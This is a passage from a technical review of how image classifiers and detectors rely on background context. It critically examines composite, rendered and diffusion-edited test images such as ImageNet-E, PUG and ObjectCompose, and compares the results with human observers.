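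Results on Waterbirds are also weak evidence of how much an ordinary classifier relies on the scene. The experimenters chose the 95% figure and a task with just two answers and two kinds of background. The errors show that a network will learn a strong association between scene and label if the training set contains one, but not how strong such associations are in ordinary photographs.

### Retraining a detector on altered scenes

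The detectors tested in ContextShift erred mostly by missing pasted objects, so Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained one of them, a YOLO model, to see whether altered training pictures would help. A baseline version was trained only on COCO's 118,000 training photographs, and the others on those photographs plus about 11,000 altered ones. Some alterations replaced the scene with a natural background, a plain colour, a gradient or noise. Others kept the scene but shrank, enlarged, rotated or moved one object, and filled any hole with inpainting.

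The alterations that keep the scene work much like re-pasting in place, because they expose the detector to cut-out objects without new surroundings. The clean score in the table is average precision on 990 unedited photographs held out from training. The other score is performance on pictures with new natural backgrounds relative to clean performance, so 1 would mean no loss.

| Alteration used in training | Clean score | Relative score on new backgrounds |
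|---|---|---|
| None | 0.877 | 0.346 |
| New natural background | 0.899 | 0.385 |
| Plain colour | 0.895 | 0.355 |
| Gradient | 0.900 | 0.358 |
| Noise | 0.904 | 0.355 |
| Object shrunk | 0.903 | 0.356 |
| Object enlarged | 0.888 | 0.356 |
| Object rotated | 0.899 | 0.348 |
| Object moved | 0.900 | 0.352 |

Training on any of the eight altered sets raised the clean score. Zlotnikov and colleagues attribute this to separating objects from their context, but shrinking, rotating or moving an object within its own scene helped about as much as giving it a new background. The improvement may therefore come from more varied training pictures in general. The baseline also had 9% fewer pictures, and the researchers did not test a version with 11,000 more unedited photographs to check whether that mattered.

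The clean results are weaker evidence than they look. Zlotnikov and colleagues also report 9% to 22% fewer missed objects, but the two figures are not independent, because the clean score and the number of missed objects per picture add up to exactly 1 in every row. The retrained detectors also produced 22% to 36% more boxes, and without a count of the false ones, it's hard to tell how much the detectors improved.

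The results on new backgrounds fit the context explanation somewhat better. Training on new natural backgrounds raised the score by 0.039, while the alterations that kept the scene raised it by only 0.002 to 0.010, so exposure to cut-out objects barely helped unless the scene changed too. But the same blending process produced both the training and test pictures with new backgrounds, so some of the advantage could come from familiarity with the edges it leaves.

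Even the best version recovered only a small part of the loss. Training on the same number of pictures with rotated objects raised the relative score on rotated objects from 0.594 to 0.823, closing more than half of the gap to 1. New backgrounds may be a harder problem, or the detector may need more than 11,000 examples.

The low scores are also puzzling. In the main ContextShift tests, the original YOLO model had a relative score of 0.92 to 0.93 on new backgrounds, compared with 0.346 for the retrained baseline. Zlotnikov and colleagues don't explain the difference. If the scoring made part of the loss impossible to recover, the comparison with rotation would be unfair.

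They also tested whether training on one alteration helps with others. For the detector trained on new backgrounds, they report a gain of 11.3 points on alterations it wasn't trained on. But that gain comes from comparing its average over four alterations with the baseline's average over five, and the fifth is new backgrounds, by far the baseline's worst. On the same four alterations, the detector averages 0.880 and the baseline 0.872, a gain of less than one point. With the same correction, the detector trained on moved objects, which was never trained on objects in new scenes, gains 1.4 points.

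## Human observers and computer-rendered scenes

Two other approaches don't require retraining the model. Experimenters can show the same composites to people, or they can render the object and scene together with computer graphics so that nothing has to be pasted.

If people can name an object in a composite, the editing left it recognisable, so a ruined object can't explain a model's failure on that picture. But the human result can't show whether the scene or the editing misled the model. A person can notice a bright rim around a horse and still answer "horse", while the same rim might change a network's answer. Networks may also respond to mismatched noise or compression that people can't see.

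With unlimited time, people would recognise nearly every object, leaving few errors to compare. Experimenters therefore flash each picture for a fraction of a second and sometimes follow it with a scrambled picture that interrupts further processing. This changes the task, because viewers have no time to move their eyes around the picture or inspect an edge.

### Scene consistency in psychology

Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, listed five ways in which an object normally fits its surroundings, and careless pasting can violate all of them. An object normally hides what is behind it, rests on a surface, belongs in that kind of scene, occupies a usual position there, and has a usual size relative to other objects.

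Davenport and Potter's 2004 experiment, as Davenport (2007) describes it, used edited colour photographs with one prominent object in the foreground. People named the object more accurately in a typical setting. Davenport later found that related objects also help, whether or not they suit the background. Photographs of typical settings often contain related objects, so the benefit may not come from the background alone.

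Typical backgrounds may also share colours and shapes with the object. *The influence of scene context on object recognition* repeated the experiment with pictures chosen to minimise differences in this overlap and still found a strong effect. It also found a strong effect when people knew in advance where the object would appear.

In *The role of scene summary statistics in object recognition*, people named small objects laid over scenes or over textures that kept the scenes' summary statistics but not their layout. On real scenes, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.7 times as high for objects that fit the scene as for objects that didn't (p = 0.049). On textures, the odds were about 1.2 times as high, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.545). This is weak evidence that textures have a smaller effect than real scenes, because the difference between the two estimates is about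 as large as its standard error, if the estimates are independent.

These controls address the resemblance between object and background, but not the cut edge. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, gave pictures from the human experiments to VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Its accuracy was 27 percentage points lower in incongruent scenes than in congruent ones, while people's accuracy was 14 points lower in one experiment and 13 in another. The network was evidently more sensitive than people to some difference between the two sets of pictures, which could be the scene or a cut edge that is more visible in incongruent scenes. The test used only 40 pairs of pictures, so 27 points is a net change of about 11 answers.

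### People and a network on the same composites

Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, ran a larger comparison with 2,259 COCO pictures from 55 categories. The objects came in four sizes, from about 1 to 8 degrees of visual angle. (A thumb at arm's length spans about 2 degrees.) Each object appeared in four conditions:

- the original photograph
- minimal context, which kept the pixels inside the object's bounding box and made everything else grey
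- a congruent composite, with the object pasted at the same position in another photograph that contained its category
- an incongruent composite, with the object pasted into a photograph from a different category

Online participants saw a box marking the object's location for one second, then the picture for 200 milliseconds, and typed one word. Their answer counted as correct if it matched any answer given by other people who viewed the original photograph with no time limit.

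Zhang and colleagues also built a network, CATNet, that receives an enlarged crop of the object along with the whole picture. They trained it on unedited photographs, and it had to choose among the 55 categories. Bomatter and colleagues later published these accuracies, in percent, for people and CATNet:

| Viewer | Object size | Original | Congruent | Minimal | Incongruent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
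| People | 1° | 56.0 | 18.8 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| People | 2° | 66.8 | 48.6 | 38.9 | 22.3 |
| People | 4° | 78.9 | 66.0 | 62.0 | 38.8 |
| People | 8° | 88.7 | 70.7 | 77.4 | 59.0 |
| CATNet | 1° | 37.5 | 29.2 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| CATNet | 2° | 53.0 | 46.5 | 22.1 | 10.9 |
| CATNet | 4° | 72.8 | 71.2 | 38.9 | 24.5 |
| CATNet | 8° | 81.8 | 78.9 | 74.8 | 47.6 |

From these figures, pasting itself seems to impair people more than the network. When the drop is split as on ImageNet-9, recomposition accounts for 13 to 37 points for people and 2 to 8 for CATNet. The further drop from congruent to incongruent composites is 12 to 27 points for people and 26 to 47 for CATNet.

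Zhang and colleagues suggest that people did worse on congruent composites because of wrong relative sizes, unnatural boundaries, or the loss of cues specific to the original photograph. The lost cues probably matter most for tiny objects. A computer mouse one degree wide may be recognisable mainly because it lies beside a keyboard. If it is pasted at the same coordinates in another photograph of a desk, it may appear on the wall.

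CATNet's small loss may be less impressive than it seems, because each congruent background came from a photograph that already contained an object of the right category. Unless the pasted object covered the original one, CATNet could have used the original to identify the category. People could have done the same, though they had only 200 milliseconds and a box marking where to look.

### Can artifacts produce the same order?

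Both people and CATNet did worse on incongruent composites than with minimal context, at every size. Minimal context also removes nearly all of the scene, so the loss of a helpful scene can't explain the difference. Something in the incongruent images must make recognition harder, and the obvious candidate is scenery that suggests a wrong answer.

But an incongruent composite also has a cut edge around the object. The minimal-context picture has no such edge, and it keeps slivers of the original surroundings in the corners of the box. Artifacts could therefore produce the same order without any misleading effect from the scene.

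Bomatter and colleagues gave DenseNet, a convolutional network, only the cropped box, which contained almost none of the scene. Its accuracy was still lower with the incongruent crop than with the minimal one, by 1.3, 6.7, 11.7 and 11.4 points from the smallest size to the largest. For people, the differences were 4.2, 16.6, 23.2 and 18.4 points. Damaged edges and a few new background pixels are evidently enough to make accuracy lower with incongruent composites than with minimal context. Such a drop is therefore weaker evidence that incongruent scenes actively mislead than it first appears.

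The difference between congruent and incongruent composites is better evidence, since both have cut edges. For the three larger object sizes, the difference was 3 to 7 points for DenseNet and 31 to 47 for CATNet. For the smallest objects, DenseNet did slightly better on incongruent composites. Traces close to the object are therefore unlikely to explain most of CATNet's gap, though CATNet might be more sensitive to them. The crop also doesn't show whether the object is the wrong size for its new scene.

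At the three smaller sizes, people did better with congruent composites than with minimal context. Edges can't explain this either, because they should have made the composites harder. At the largest size, people did 6.7 points worse with congruent composites. A large object is easy to recognise without its scene, so the new surroundings may have given little help to offset the added clutter and artifacts.

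Zhang and colleagues also pasted objects onto textures that preserved low-level image statistics without showing a recognisable scene. People were slightly less accurate on these images than on images with minimal context. Some of the harm from incongruent composites may therefore come from clutter or visible edges rather than from the scene's misleading meaning.

Edits to parts of the picture away from the object seem to matter less. When the experimenters cut the photograph into four large pieces and shuffled all but the one containing the object, people did as well as with the original. Blurring the surroundings by up to 8 pixels also made no detectable difference, despite the abrupt change in sharpness around the object. Finer shuffling and stronger blur reduced accuracy, but they also destroyed more of the scene.

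### Depth and viewing time

How much people rely on context also depends on timing. Zhang and colleagues found similar accuracy after 50, 100 and 200 milliseconds of viewing. But when a scrambled picture followed 50 or 100 milliseconds of viewing, the full scene helped less, while accuracy with minimal context didn't change. A network may therefore match people under one viewing schedule but not another.

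Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues (2020), in *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation*, used an even shorter flash, 32 milliseconds, followed by a scrambled picture. They pasted objects from 27 categories onto white, typical and atypical backgrounds. They balanced the combinations of object, background and position across participants so that an unusually recognisable object couldn't raise scores in just one condition. The 38 people in the analysis did best on white backgrounds, less well on typical ones and worst on atypical ones.

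Seijdel and colleagues also tested seven ResNet networks, with 6 to 152 layers. These did at least as well on typical backgrounds as on white. All did worse on atypical backgrounds, but the gap between typical and atypical shrank as the networks got deeper. The researchers concluded that deeper networks are better at selecting the object's features and ignoring the rest.

Part of the shrinking gap could come from the scoring. A network's answer counted as correct if the right category was among its top five, and deeper networks are more accurate overall, which leaves less room for a gap in percentage points. The networks were also tested on larger, centred objects, while people saw smaller ones in any of nine positions, so the human and network scores aren't directly comparable.

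In a further test, adding visual noise to an atypical background raised the networks' accuracy. The noise made the scenery harder to read but left the cut-out and any fringe around it in the picture, so the improvement suggests that the scenery had been lowering accuracy. This isn't conclusive, because noise could also make a seam less conspicuous.

In a pilot experiment, Seijdel and colleagues placed computer-rendered objects on photographed backgrounds and, surprisingly, people did equally well in congruent and incongruent scenes. They suggest this may be because the clash in style made the objects easier to separate from the background, or because the objects were large. If the first explanation is right, an artifact can hide a context effect as well as imitate one.

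### Rendering the whole room

Rendering the background too avoids this clash. Bomatter and colleagues made their rendered rooms in VirtualHome, a simulated household built on the Unity game engine. The engine draws the mug, the table and the wall from three-dimensional models, and computes their edges, light and shadow together. Their 15,773 pictures show 36 kinds of household object in six conditions:

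| Condition | What changes | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Normal context | nothing | 2,309 |
| No context | grey or random noise replaces the surroundings | 2,309 |
| Gravity | the object floats 0.25 metres above its usual place | 2,934 |
| Co-occurrence | the object rests in an unlikely place, such as a microwave in a bathroom | 1,453 |
| Gravity and co-occurrence | the object floats in an unlikely place | 910 |
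| Size | the object is two, three or four times its usual size | 5,858 |

The normal-context pictures serve as a matched-paste control because the same software produces both them and the pictures with violations. The separate conditions also let researchers tell which kind of violation matters, which they can't do with an ordinary incongruent composite.

Karev (2021) tested people with the same procedure as Zhang and colleagues. The thesis, *Context-Robust Object Recognition via Object Manipulations in a Synthetic 3D Environment*, came from the same project and reports an average accuracy of 71%. People were more accurate with normal context than in the other conditions, by an average of 19.5 points for objects smaller than 2 degrees and 10.7 points for larger ones. They did worse when an object floated in an unlikely place than when it had no context. They also became less accurate as the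 experimenters enlarged an object, even though larger objects are usually easier to recognise.

These pictures had no seam, so they are stronger evidence that a scene can actively mislead people. However, moving or enlarging an object in a rendered room changes more than its plausibility. The combined condition put objects near walls, windows and doorways, where the light and the amount of clutter may differ. An enlarged object also hides more of its surroundings, and a texture designed for a small mug may look crude on one four times the size.

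Rendering software can also introduce faults. Karev's thesis describes rooms that were too dark because of lighting bugs, cameras outside the apartment, and objects that collided with each other. The researchers removed some of these pictures automatically, but had to check for collisions and partial occlusion by hand, sometimes in more than 10,000 pictures. The thesis says that floating objects were raised by one metre rather than 0.25, and gives different numbers of pictures for two conditions, so it may describe another version of the dataset.

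### Do models fail in the same way as people?

Bomatter and colleagues also introduced a network of their own, CRTNet. It makes one prediction from the object alone and another from the object and its surroundings, then combines them:

final prediction = p × (object alone) + (1 − p) × (object with context)

Here p is the network's estimated confidence in the object-only prediction. If p is 0.9, the surroundings can influence only a tenth of the final prediction.

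CRTNet was trained on COCO photographs and tested on the 16 categories that COCO shares with the rendered rooms. Its accuracy was 4 points higher with normal context than with no context. For small objects, every violation of normal context lowered its accuracy below the no-context level, similar to the effect on people of objects floating in unlikely places.

Across the 12 combinations of condition and object size, CRTNet's accuracies correlated with people's at 0.89. A version that used only CRTNet's object prediction reached the same correlation, so the result does not show that CRTNet uses context as people do. DenseNet, given only the cropped object, reached 0.66. Much of the agreement may come from large objects being easier than small ones for both people and networks.

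CRTNet was clearly sensitive to context in the cut-and-paste pictures, scoring 21 to 40 points higher on congruent composites than on incongruent ones. It also scored 10 to 33 points higher on the original photographs than with minimal context, far more than the 4-point benefit from context in the rendered rooms. The photographs and rendered rooms differ in their images and categories, and minimal context isn't quite the same as no context. Still, a network trained on photographs may be less able to use a rendered kitchen as a cue, in which case tests with rendered scenes would understate how much it ordinarily relies on context.

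### Rendered objects in photographed places

In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) combined rendered objects with photographed surroundings. Their software places a three-dimensional object in a panorama that records how much light arrives from each direction, and uses that light to illuminate the object. The highlights therefore fall on the correct side, which pasting can't ensure. But the panorama has no solid surfaces, so an object in a random position can still lack support.

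In one test, ResNet-18 classified images of a coffee mug in 408 places. It did best against skies, fields and mountains and worst in indoor scenes and cities, although it should have done best indoors if it relied on typical surroundings. Backgrounds with more edges tended to give lower accuracy, which suggests that clutter mattered more than plausibility. Clutter is a separate factor from compositing artifacts and from whether the mug belongs in the scene, and it can easily confound a comparison of congruent and incongruent scenes.

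The mug, however, was a poor test object. ResNet-18 recognised it in only 13.4% of renders, even in an easy pose on a plain white background, compared with 42% of ImageNet's mug photographs. It recognised the baseball in 100% of renders and 66% of photographs. A single three-dimensional model can be much harder or easier to recognise than its category, and rendering it in 408 places doesn't make it more representative.

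Rendering also allows tests that would be awkward with cut-outs. Leclerc and colleagues filled the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The network's prediction stayed the same across all mixtures at only 20.7% of viewpoints, and it was most likely to be "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee. The mug and its room were unchanged, so the contents must have caused the difference.

To test whether such failures occur outside the simulation, the researchers modelled a real room and rendered scanned objects in it. For each object, they chose five renders that the network classified correctly and five that it misclassified, then recreated those arrangements in the room and photographed them. In 85% of cases, the network was either right on both the render and the photograph or wrong on both. If the results were unrelated, they would agree about half the time, because the network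 had classified half of the chosen renders correctly.

The agreement was better for simple, non-metallic objects such as a bowl or mug than for a hammer or drill, probably because reflective surfaces are hard to model. The test supports the simulated effects of pose and position. But because all the photographs came from one room, it provides little evidence about whether the differences among the 408 backgrounds would hold in photographs.

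### One animal in 64 places

*PUG* (2023) is a set of image collections made with Unreal Engine, another game engine. One collection combines 70 animal models with 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four surface textures and four camera angles, for a total of 215,040 pictures. Exactly the same elephant appears on a road and in a museum, so the researchers argue that if a network recognises it only on the road, the background must have caused the failure in the museum.

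Changing the background caused the network to fail on the elephant in the museum, but that doesn't show that the network expected elephants on roads. The museum may be darker or more cluttered. Comparing many animals across the same places would help, because if most of them are also harder to recognize in the museum, darkness or clutter is a more likely cause than an expectation about elephants.

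A training experiment in *PUG* comes closer to isolating learned context. A ResNet-50 trained on 50 of the backgrounds recognised animals on the other 14 with 80% accuracy. When the network also saw some of the animals on every background during training, it did worse at recognising the remaining animals on those 14 backgrounds. Familiarity with the backgrounds alone would not be expected to lower accuracy, so the network had probably learned to associate them with the few animals it had seen there. Pasting can't explain the drop, because the same engine rendered every training and test image.

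*PUG* also measures how backgrounds change a model's internal representation. A vision-language model, trained on pictures with captions, turns each picture into a list of numbers, which changes when an animal is moved to another background. *PUG* compares the changes for two animals using the same cosine as Bersch and colleagues' distance scale, which is 1 when both lists change in the same direction. The cosine averaged 0.78 for backgrounds across nine models, compared with 0.15 for surface textures and 0.06 for sizes. Backgrounds therefore shift the representation in much the same direction whatever the animal. This fits the idea that scenery adds evidence of its own, though the shift may be too small to change an answer.

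### Why rendered pictures need their own baseline

Rendering avoids the seam, the fringe of old background, and the mismatch in noise and compression that come from combining two photographs. But rendered images still differ from photographs, sometimes enough to overwhelm the effect of the scene.

Another *PUG* collection, with 724 object models from 151 ImageNet categories, shows how large this difference can be. A ResNet-50 scored 81.5% on ImageNet photographs and 29.5% when the backgrounds of the rendered objects varied. Most of this 52-point drop could come from synthetic surfaces, unrepresentative models or other features of the rendering rather than from the backgrounds, because the same network scored only 38.1% when the camera turned sideways around the object and 35.7% when the object's size varied. The other ten networks scored 62.9% to 85.8% on photographs and 20.5% to 42.0% when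 the rendered objects' backgrounds varied.

The split used for composites also works for rendered scenes, with accuracy on rendered congruent pictures as the middle figure. Bomatter and colleagues' normal-context pictures can provide that figure, at least for household objects. The *PUG* score averages over all 64 backgrounds without separating suitable from unsuitable ones, so it can't be used for this.

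Even with that baseline, a rendered scene may affect a network differently from a real one. If the network barely recognises a synthetic mug, a misleading room could change its answer more easily than it would for a photographed mug. If the network doesn't recognise the synthetic room either, the room could have less influence. Leclerc and colleagues' matched photographs could test this if they showed the same objects in several rooms, both suitable and unsuitable.

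## Replacing backgrounds with diffusion models

Rendered scenes avoid seams but don't look like photographs. As a compromise, a diffusion model can keep a photographed object and generate only the background around it.

### Drawing a background around an object

Diffusion models learn from pictures with added noise. After t steps of noise, a picture x becomes

x_t = √k_t · x + √(1 − k_t) · ε

where ε is random noise and k_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises. The network learns to predict ε from x_t. To generate a picture, it starts from a noisy one, predicts the noise, removes a little of it, and repeats. Background editing adds a mask:

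1. A person or a segmentation model marks the object's pixels.
2. The experimenter chooses a starting point for the background, which is either the original photograph with noise added or pure noise. A partly noised photograph keeps much of its old layout, while pure noise keeps nothing.
3. The network removes a little noise from the whole picture, often guided by a text prompt.
4. The program puts the original object back, with as much noise as the background still has at that step.
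5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the noise is gone.

Step 4 applies the same weighted average as ordinary pasting, but many times instead of once. After each round, the network processes the object and background together, so it can redraw the background to fit the object.

Many newer models work on a latent, a smaller grid of numbers that represents the picture, and a decoder turns the finished latent into pixels. Some inpainting models also take the object and mask as inputs at every step, which can replace step 4.

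Generating a new background around the object with a diffusion model should remove several traces that pasting leaves. The network generates the pixels beside the object's outline to fit those inside it, so there is no hard seam. It can also put ground under an animal's feet, add a shadow, and match the background's perspective to the object's.

The light on the object is harder to correct. If the prompt asks for a sunset, the program still restores a dog lit by the midday sun. Any rim of old background inside the mask also survives. The network may hide the rim by drawing something of the same colour next to it, but this carries a little of the old scene into the new one. Generators also add faults, such as faint traces from the decoder and extra parts drawn beyond the object's outline.

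### ImageNet-E

In *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) made 11 edited versions of each of 4,352 photographs from 373 mostly animal categories. They left out people because their diffusion model drew them badly.

Some of the edits make the background simpler or more complex. The measure of complexity uses the Fourier transform, which breaks a picture into waves of different widths, and adds up the strengths of all the waves. At each denoising step, the program estimates the finished picture, calculates which changes would raise this total, and nudges the background to raise or lower it. A setting called λ controls the size and direction of the nudge. It is 20 for more complex backgrounds and −20 for simpler ones. In an adversarial version, the program instead nudges the background to make a separate classifier fail.

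To change an object's size, position or direction, the program removes the object and fills the hole by inpainting. It then puts the altered object into the filled background and blends the two with a short run of denoising. The table gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points. CLIP is a vision-language model, used here without training on ImageNet's labels.

| Edit | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt-B | CLIP |
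|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added and removed, no other change | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 4.9 |
| Simpler background | 7.3 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 11.6 |
| More complex background | 13.4 | 8.4 | 4.9 | 15.3 |
| Adversarial background | 29.9 | 26.6 | 16.5 | 36.1 |
| Background from another photograph | 13.3 | 11.0 | 6.0 | 20.1 |
| Object shrunk to 5% of the picture | 21.3 | 14.5 | 9.5 | 25.3 |
| Object shrunk to 5% and moved | 26.5 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 28.9 |
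| Object rotated | 25.1 | 15.0 | 13.0 | 21.6 |

The first row is a same-context edit, which replaces the background with a generated one of the same kind. Here λ is zero, so the network redraws the old background without being guided toward any particular change. Li and colleagues conclude that the editing itself does negligible harm.

That is a fair conclusion for the denoising, but the result for simpler backgrounds is puzzling. Li and colleagues expected objects to be easier to see against simple backgrounds, yet simplifying the background lowered accuracy in every model. Averaged over the 14 conventional networks in their main comparison, accuracy fell by 1.3 points with no push, 5.9 with simpler backgrounds and 8.5 with more complex ones. Complex backgrounds therefore lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points more than simple ones did, and most of the other 5.9 points were lost whichever way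 the program pushed.

One possible reason is that both pushes move the background away from scenery that helps recognition. Another is that a strong push degrades the image in ways that plain denoising doesn't. Testing a push of the same strength in an arbitrary direction would help distinguish these explanations.

The first row is also the wrong baseline for the lower half of the table, because its images were made without removing the object, inpainting the hole or transplanting anything. A better baseline would remove the object, inpaint the hole, and put the object back at its original size and position. The closest available edit enlarges the object as far as the frame allows, and it lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 3.5 points in the 14 networks. But the enlarged object covers most of the inpainted area, which a shrunken object leaves exposed along with any remains of the original animal.

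The moved objects had already been shrunk to 5% of the picture, so moving them accounts for only 5.2 of ResNet-50's 26.5 points.

Li and colleagues checked that the edited pictures still resemble photographs using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much two sets of pictures differ in a network's features. For changes of size, the distance was 50.6 with simple pasting and 32.6 with diffusion. They also recalculated ResNet-50's internal averages on the edited pictures, which usually raises accuracy when noise or blur has shifted every picture in the same way. With complex backgrounds, accuracy went from 79.34% to 79.33%. The edits therefore probably don't cause such a uniform shift, but neither test would reveal a trace confined to the object's outline.

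Outlines may matter. Accuracy fell most for animals with thin limbs on plain backgrounds, including a drop of 47 points for black widow spiders. A complex background may hide thin legs. The masks may also have missed parts of the legs, in which case the diffusion model would have drawn over the features that identify the spider.

Other tests replaced the background with a pattern. ResNet-50's accuracy fell 28 to 30 points with stripes, checks or a design called the eight diagrams, and 36 points with a leopard pattern. Leopard is an ImageNet category, so that background supplies evidence for a wrong answer, but the patterns that depict no animal caused most of the same drop. Clutter or camouflage could explain much of the drop, even if the model doesn't associate animals with particular habitats.

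### Backgrounds from text prompts

*ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) generated new backgrounds from pure noise, guided by a text description. A segmentation model found the object from its class name, and another model, BLIP-2, captioned the original photograph. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, then produced the background in 20 steps.

At each step it predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

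noise = n₀ + g (n₁ − n₀)

Here n₀ is the prediction without the prompt, n₁ is the prediction with it, and g was 7.5. A high g makes the background follow the prompt closely.

Each prompt was the object's class name, the BLIP-2 caption, or a request for a coloured or textured background. Malik and colleagues tried four colour prompts and four texture prompts and report the worst result from each set, which makes these conditions look somewhat harder than they typically are. The average accuracy of seven classifiers trained on ImageNet ranged from 80.2% to 89.0% across the four texture prompts.

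These are the percentage accuracies on 5,505 ImageNet photographs from 582 categories. The last row is for a version of DINOv2 with extra tokens called registers. DINOv2 is a network trained mostly without labels.

| Models | Original | Class name | Caption | Colour | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98.7 | 97.2 | 94.5 | 89.4 | 83.2 |
| Seven ImageNet classifiers | 98.3 | 95.8 | 92.1 | 85.2 | 80.2 |
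| Seven CLIP models | 79.1 | 82.9 | 72.2 | 61.2 | 59.8 |
| Seven EVA-CLIP models | 93.3 | 93.0 | 85.1 | 83.4 | 82.6 |
| Three DINOv2 models | 98.3 | 96.6 | 92.7 | 90.6 | 90.0 |

The class-name and caption backgrounds can both serve as same-context edits, because they ask for scenery that suits the object. With the caption as the control, ResNet-50's loss on textures splits like this:

98.65 − 83.21 = (98.65 − 94.46) + (94.46 − 83.21) = 4.19 + 11.25

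With the class name as the control, the two parts are 1.41 and 14.03.

The caption prompt is a better control than the class-name prompt. Malik and colleagues also masked the objects and ran the models on the backgrounds alone. The CLIP models predicted the masked object's class for 20.1% of the original backgrounds, 24.6% of the caption backgrounds and 34.6% of the class-name backgrounds. Naming the class in the prompt evidently adds evidence for it to the background, perhaps because the generator draws a second animal or extends the first. This would also explain why CLIP did better on class-name backgrounds than on the original photographs. Malik and colleagues suggest another reason, that the generator's text encoder comes from CLIP.

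The background-only test also helps show how much a mask's outline reveals about the object. On coloured and textured backgrounds, which contain no scenery, the CLIP models still named about 6% of the masked objects. That is far above chance and probably due largely to the outline. On original backgrounds they named 20.1%, so most of that figure must come from something else, such as scenery or remains of the object outside the mask.

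### How much the caption edit costs

The 4.19 points that ResNet-50 lost on caption backgrounds may overstate the harm done by the editing. Malik and colleagues kept only photographs that a group of seven classifiers mostly got right, then tested the same seven. A borderline picture was kept only if the classifiers happened to answer correctly, so almost any change to the pictures would lower their accuracy.

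A second collection avoids this selection. It contains 1,127 COCO photographs, which the researchers picked by hand for a clear boundary between object and background, and they trained the classifiers on COCO. These are ResNet-50's results on both collections:

| Collection | Original | Caption | Texture | Original − caption | Caption − texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 98.7 | 94.5 | 83.2 | 4.2 | 11.3 |
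| COCO | 88.6 | 88.5 | 70.7 | 0.1 | 17.8 |

The caption edit barely reduced accuracy on COCO. Selection could explain the difference, but so could COCO's fewer and broader categories, which hide small mistakes. COCO photographs also contain several objects, and redrawing the background may have removed some that the classifier could have labeled instead.

Selection can't explain all of the caption losses on ImageNet. The EVA-CLIP models, later relatives of CLIP, weren't used to choose the pictures and still lost 8.2 points with the caption backgrounds. Replacing those backgrounds with textures lowered their accuracy by only 2.5 points more, compared with 12.4 for CLIP. DINOv2 lost 5.6 points with the caption backgrounds and another 2.7 with the textures. For these newer models, most of the drop came with the caption backgrounds, which still suit the object.

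A caption background can contain newly drawn objects that compete for the label, which a plain red one usually can't. If these objects cause mistakes, the caption control includes errors that are absent from the colour pictures, and the subtraction underestimates the effect of losing the scene. It would therefore be hasty to conclude that the classifiers barely use scenes.

Colours and textures, like the plain fills discussed earlier, are not incongruent scenes. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that a busy texture can also camouflage the object. They generated realistic scenes from other prompts too, but show these only as examples, without reporting accuracy. They therefore don't report the comparison most relevant to context, between a dog in its usual scenery and the same dog somewhere dogs don't go.

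CLIP-style models classify a picture by comparing it with a sentence for each category, such as "a photo of a fish". The largest EVA-CLIP model's accuracy fell from 95.8% on original photographs to 88.3% on coloured backgrounds, but recovered to 93.0% when the sentences also mentioned a vivid colourful background. Malik and colleagues take this as evidence that unwanted objects in the background weren't causing the errors. The recovery also suggests that the object was still recognisable in many of the failures, and that the colour had made the picture a poorer match for sentences that didn't mention it.

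BLIP-2 described the original and edited pictures, and the similarity score between the two descriptions was 0.84 for caption backgrounds and 0.66 for colour backgrounds. This captioning test is weaker evidence of error, because a description that correctly mentions a bright red background will also differ from the original description.

### The same edits in other hands

Malik and colleagues also applied the ImageNet-E edits to 1,000 of their own photographs. More complex backgrounds lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 3.1 points, compared with 13.4 in the original study, and adversarial backgrounds lowered it by 6.9 points, compared with 29.9. The researchers kept photographs with large, clearly outlined objects, which are probably harder to disrupt. They may also have used a differently trained ResNet-50. Either way, the accuracy drop on one set of photographs is a poor estimate of how much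 a model relies on backgrounds in general.

They also tested LANCE, a 2023 method by Prabhu and colleagues, on the same 1,000 photographs. LANCE uses a language model to change a few words in a picture's caption, then edits the picture to match the new caption. It doesn't protect the object with a mask, so the whole picture can change. Average accuracy fell from 97.7% to 85.4% for the seven ImageNet classifiers and from 77.4% to 59.8% for CLIP. These drops are hard to attribute to the background, since the edits often alter the object too.

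### Adversarial backgrounds

The adversarial version of *ObjectCompose* starts with the caption background, then adjusts the latent and the prompt's embedding over 30 rounds to make ResNet-50's answer worse. On 1,000 photographs, ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 2.0%. The other six classifiers, which the method did not attack directly, scored between 14.0% and 32.1%.

This search is more powerful than the one on ImageNet-9 because it can generate new backgrounds instead of choosing among existing ones, including patterns that no camera would record. Plain caption backgrounds gave an average accuracy of 91.1% on these photographs, so ordinary redrawing can't explain the failures. But the optimisation could exploit either misleading scenery or fine patterns that mean nothing to a person.

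The errors transferred less to models trained in other ways. On the same pictures, EVA-CLIP averaged 64.2% accuracy and DINOv2 with registers averaged 73.0%. A scene that would mislead any viewer should cause errors more evenly across models, so some of the effect probably depends on features that ImageNet classifiers share. EVA-CLIP and DINOv2 are also more accurate in general, which could account for part of the difference.

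### Most of the detectors' loss comes with the caption edit

Malik and colleagues ran two detectors on the edited COCO photographs and concluded that detectors withstand background changes better than classifiers do. The results for one of them, DETR, look different once the caption edit serves as a control:

| Background | Average precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Caption | 0.53 | 0.76 |
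| Colour | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Texture | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Adversarial | 0.42 | 0.62 |

Average precision fell by 12 points when the background changed to one that suited the object, and by 13 when it changed to a colour or texture. Scores for Mask R-CNN's outlines fell similarly, from 56.3 on the original images to 44.8 with caption-based backgrounds and 45.1 with colour backgrounds.

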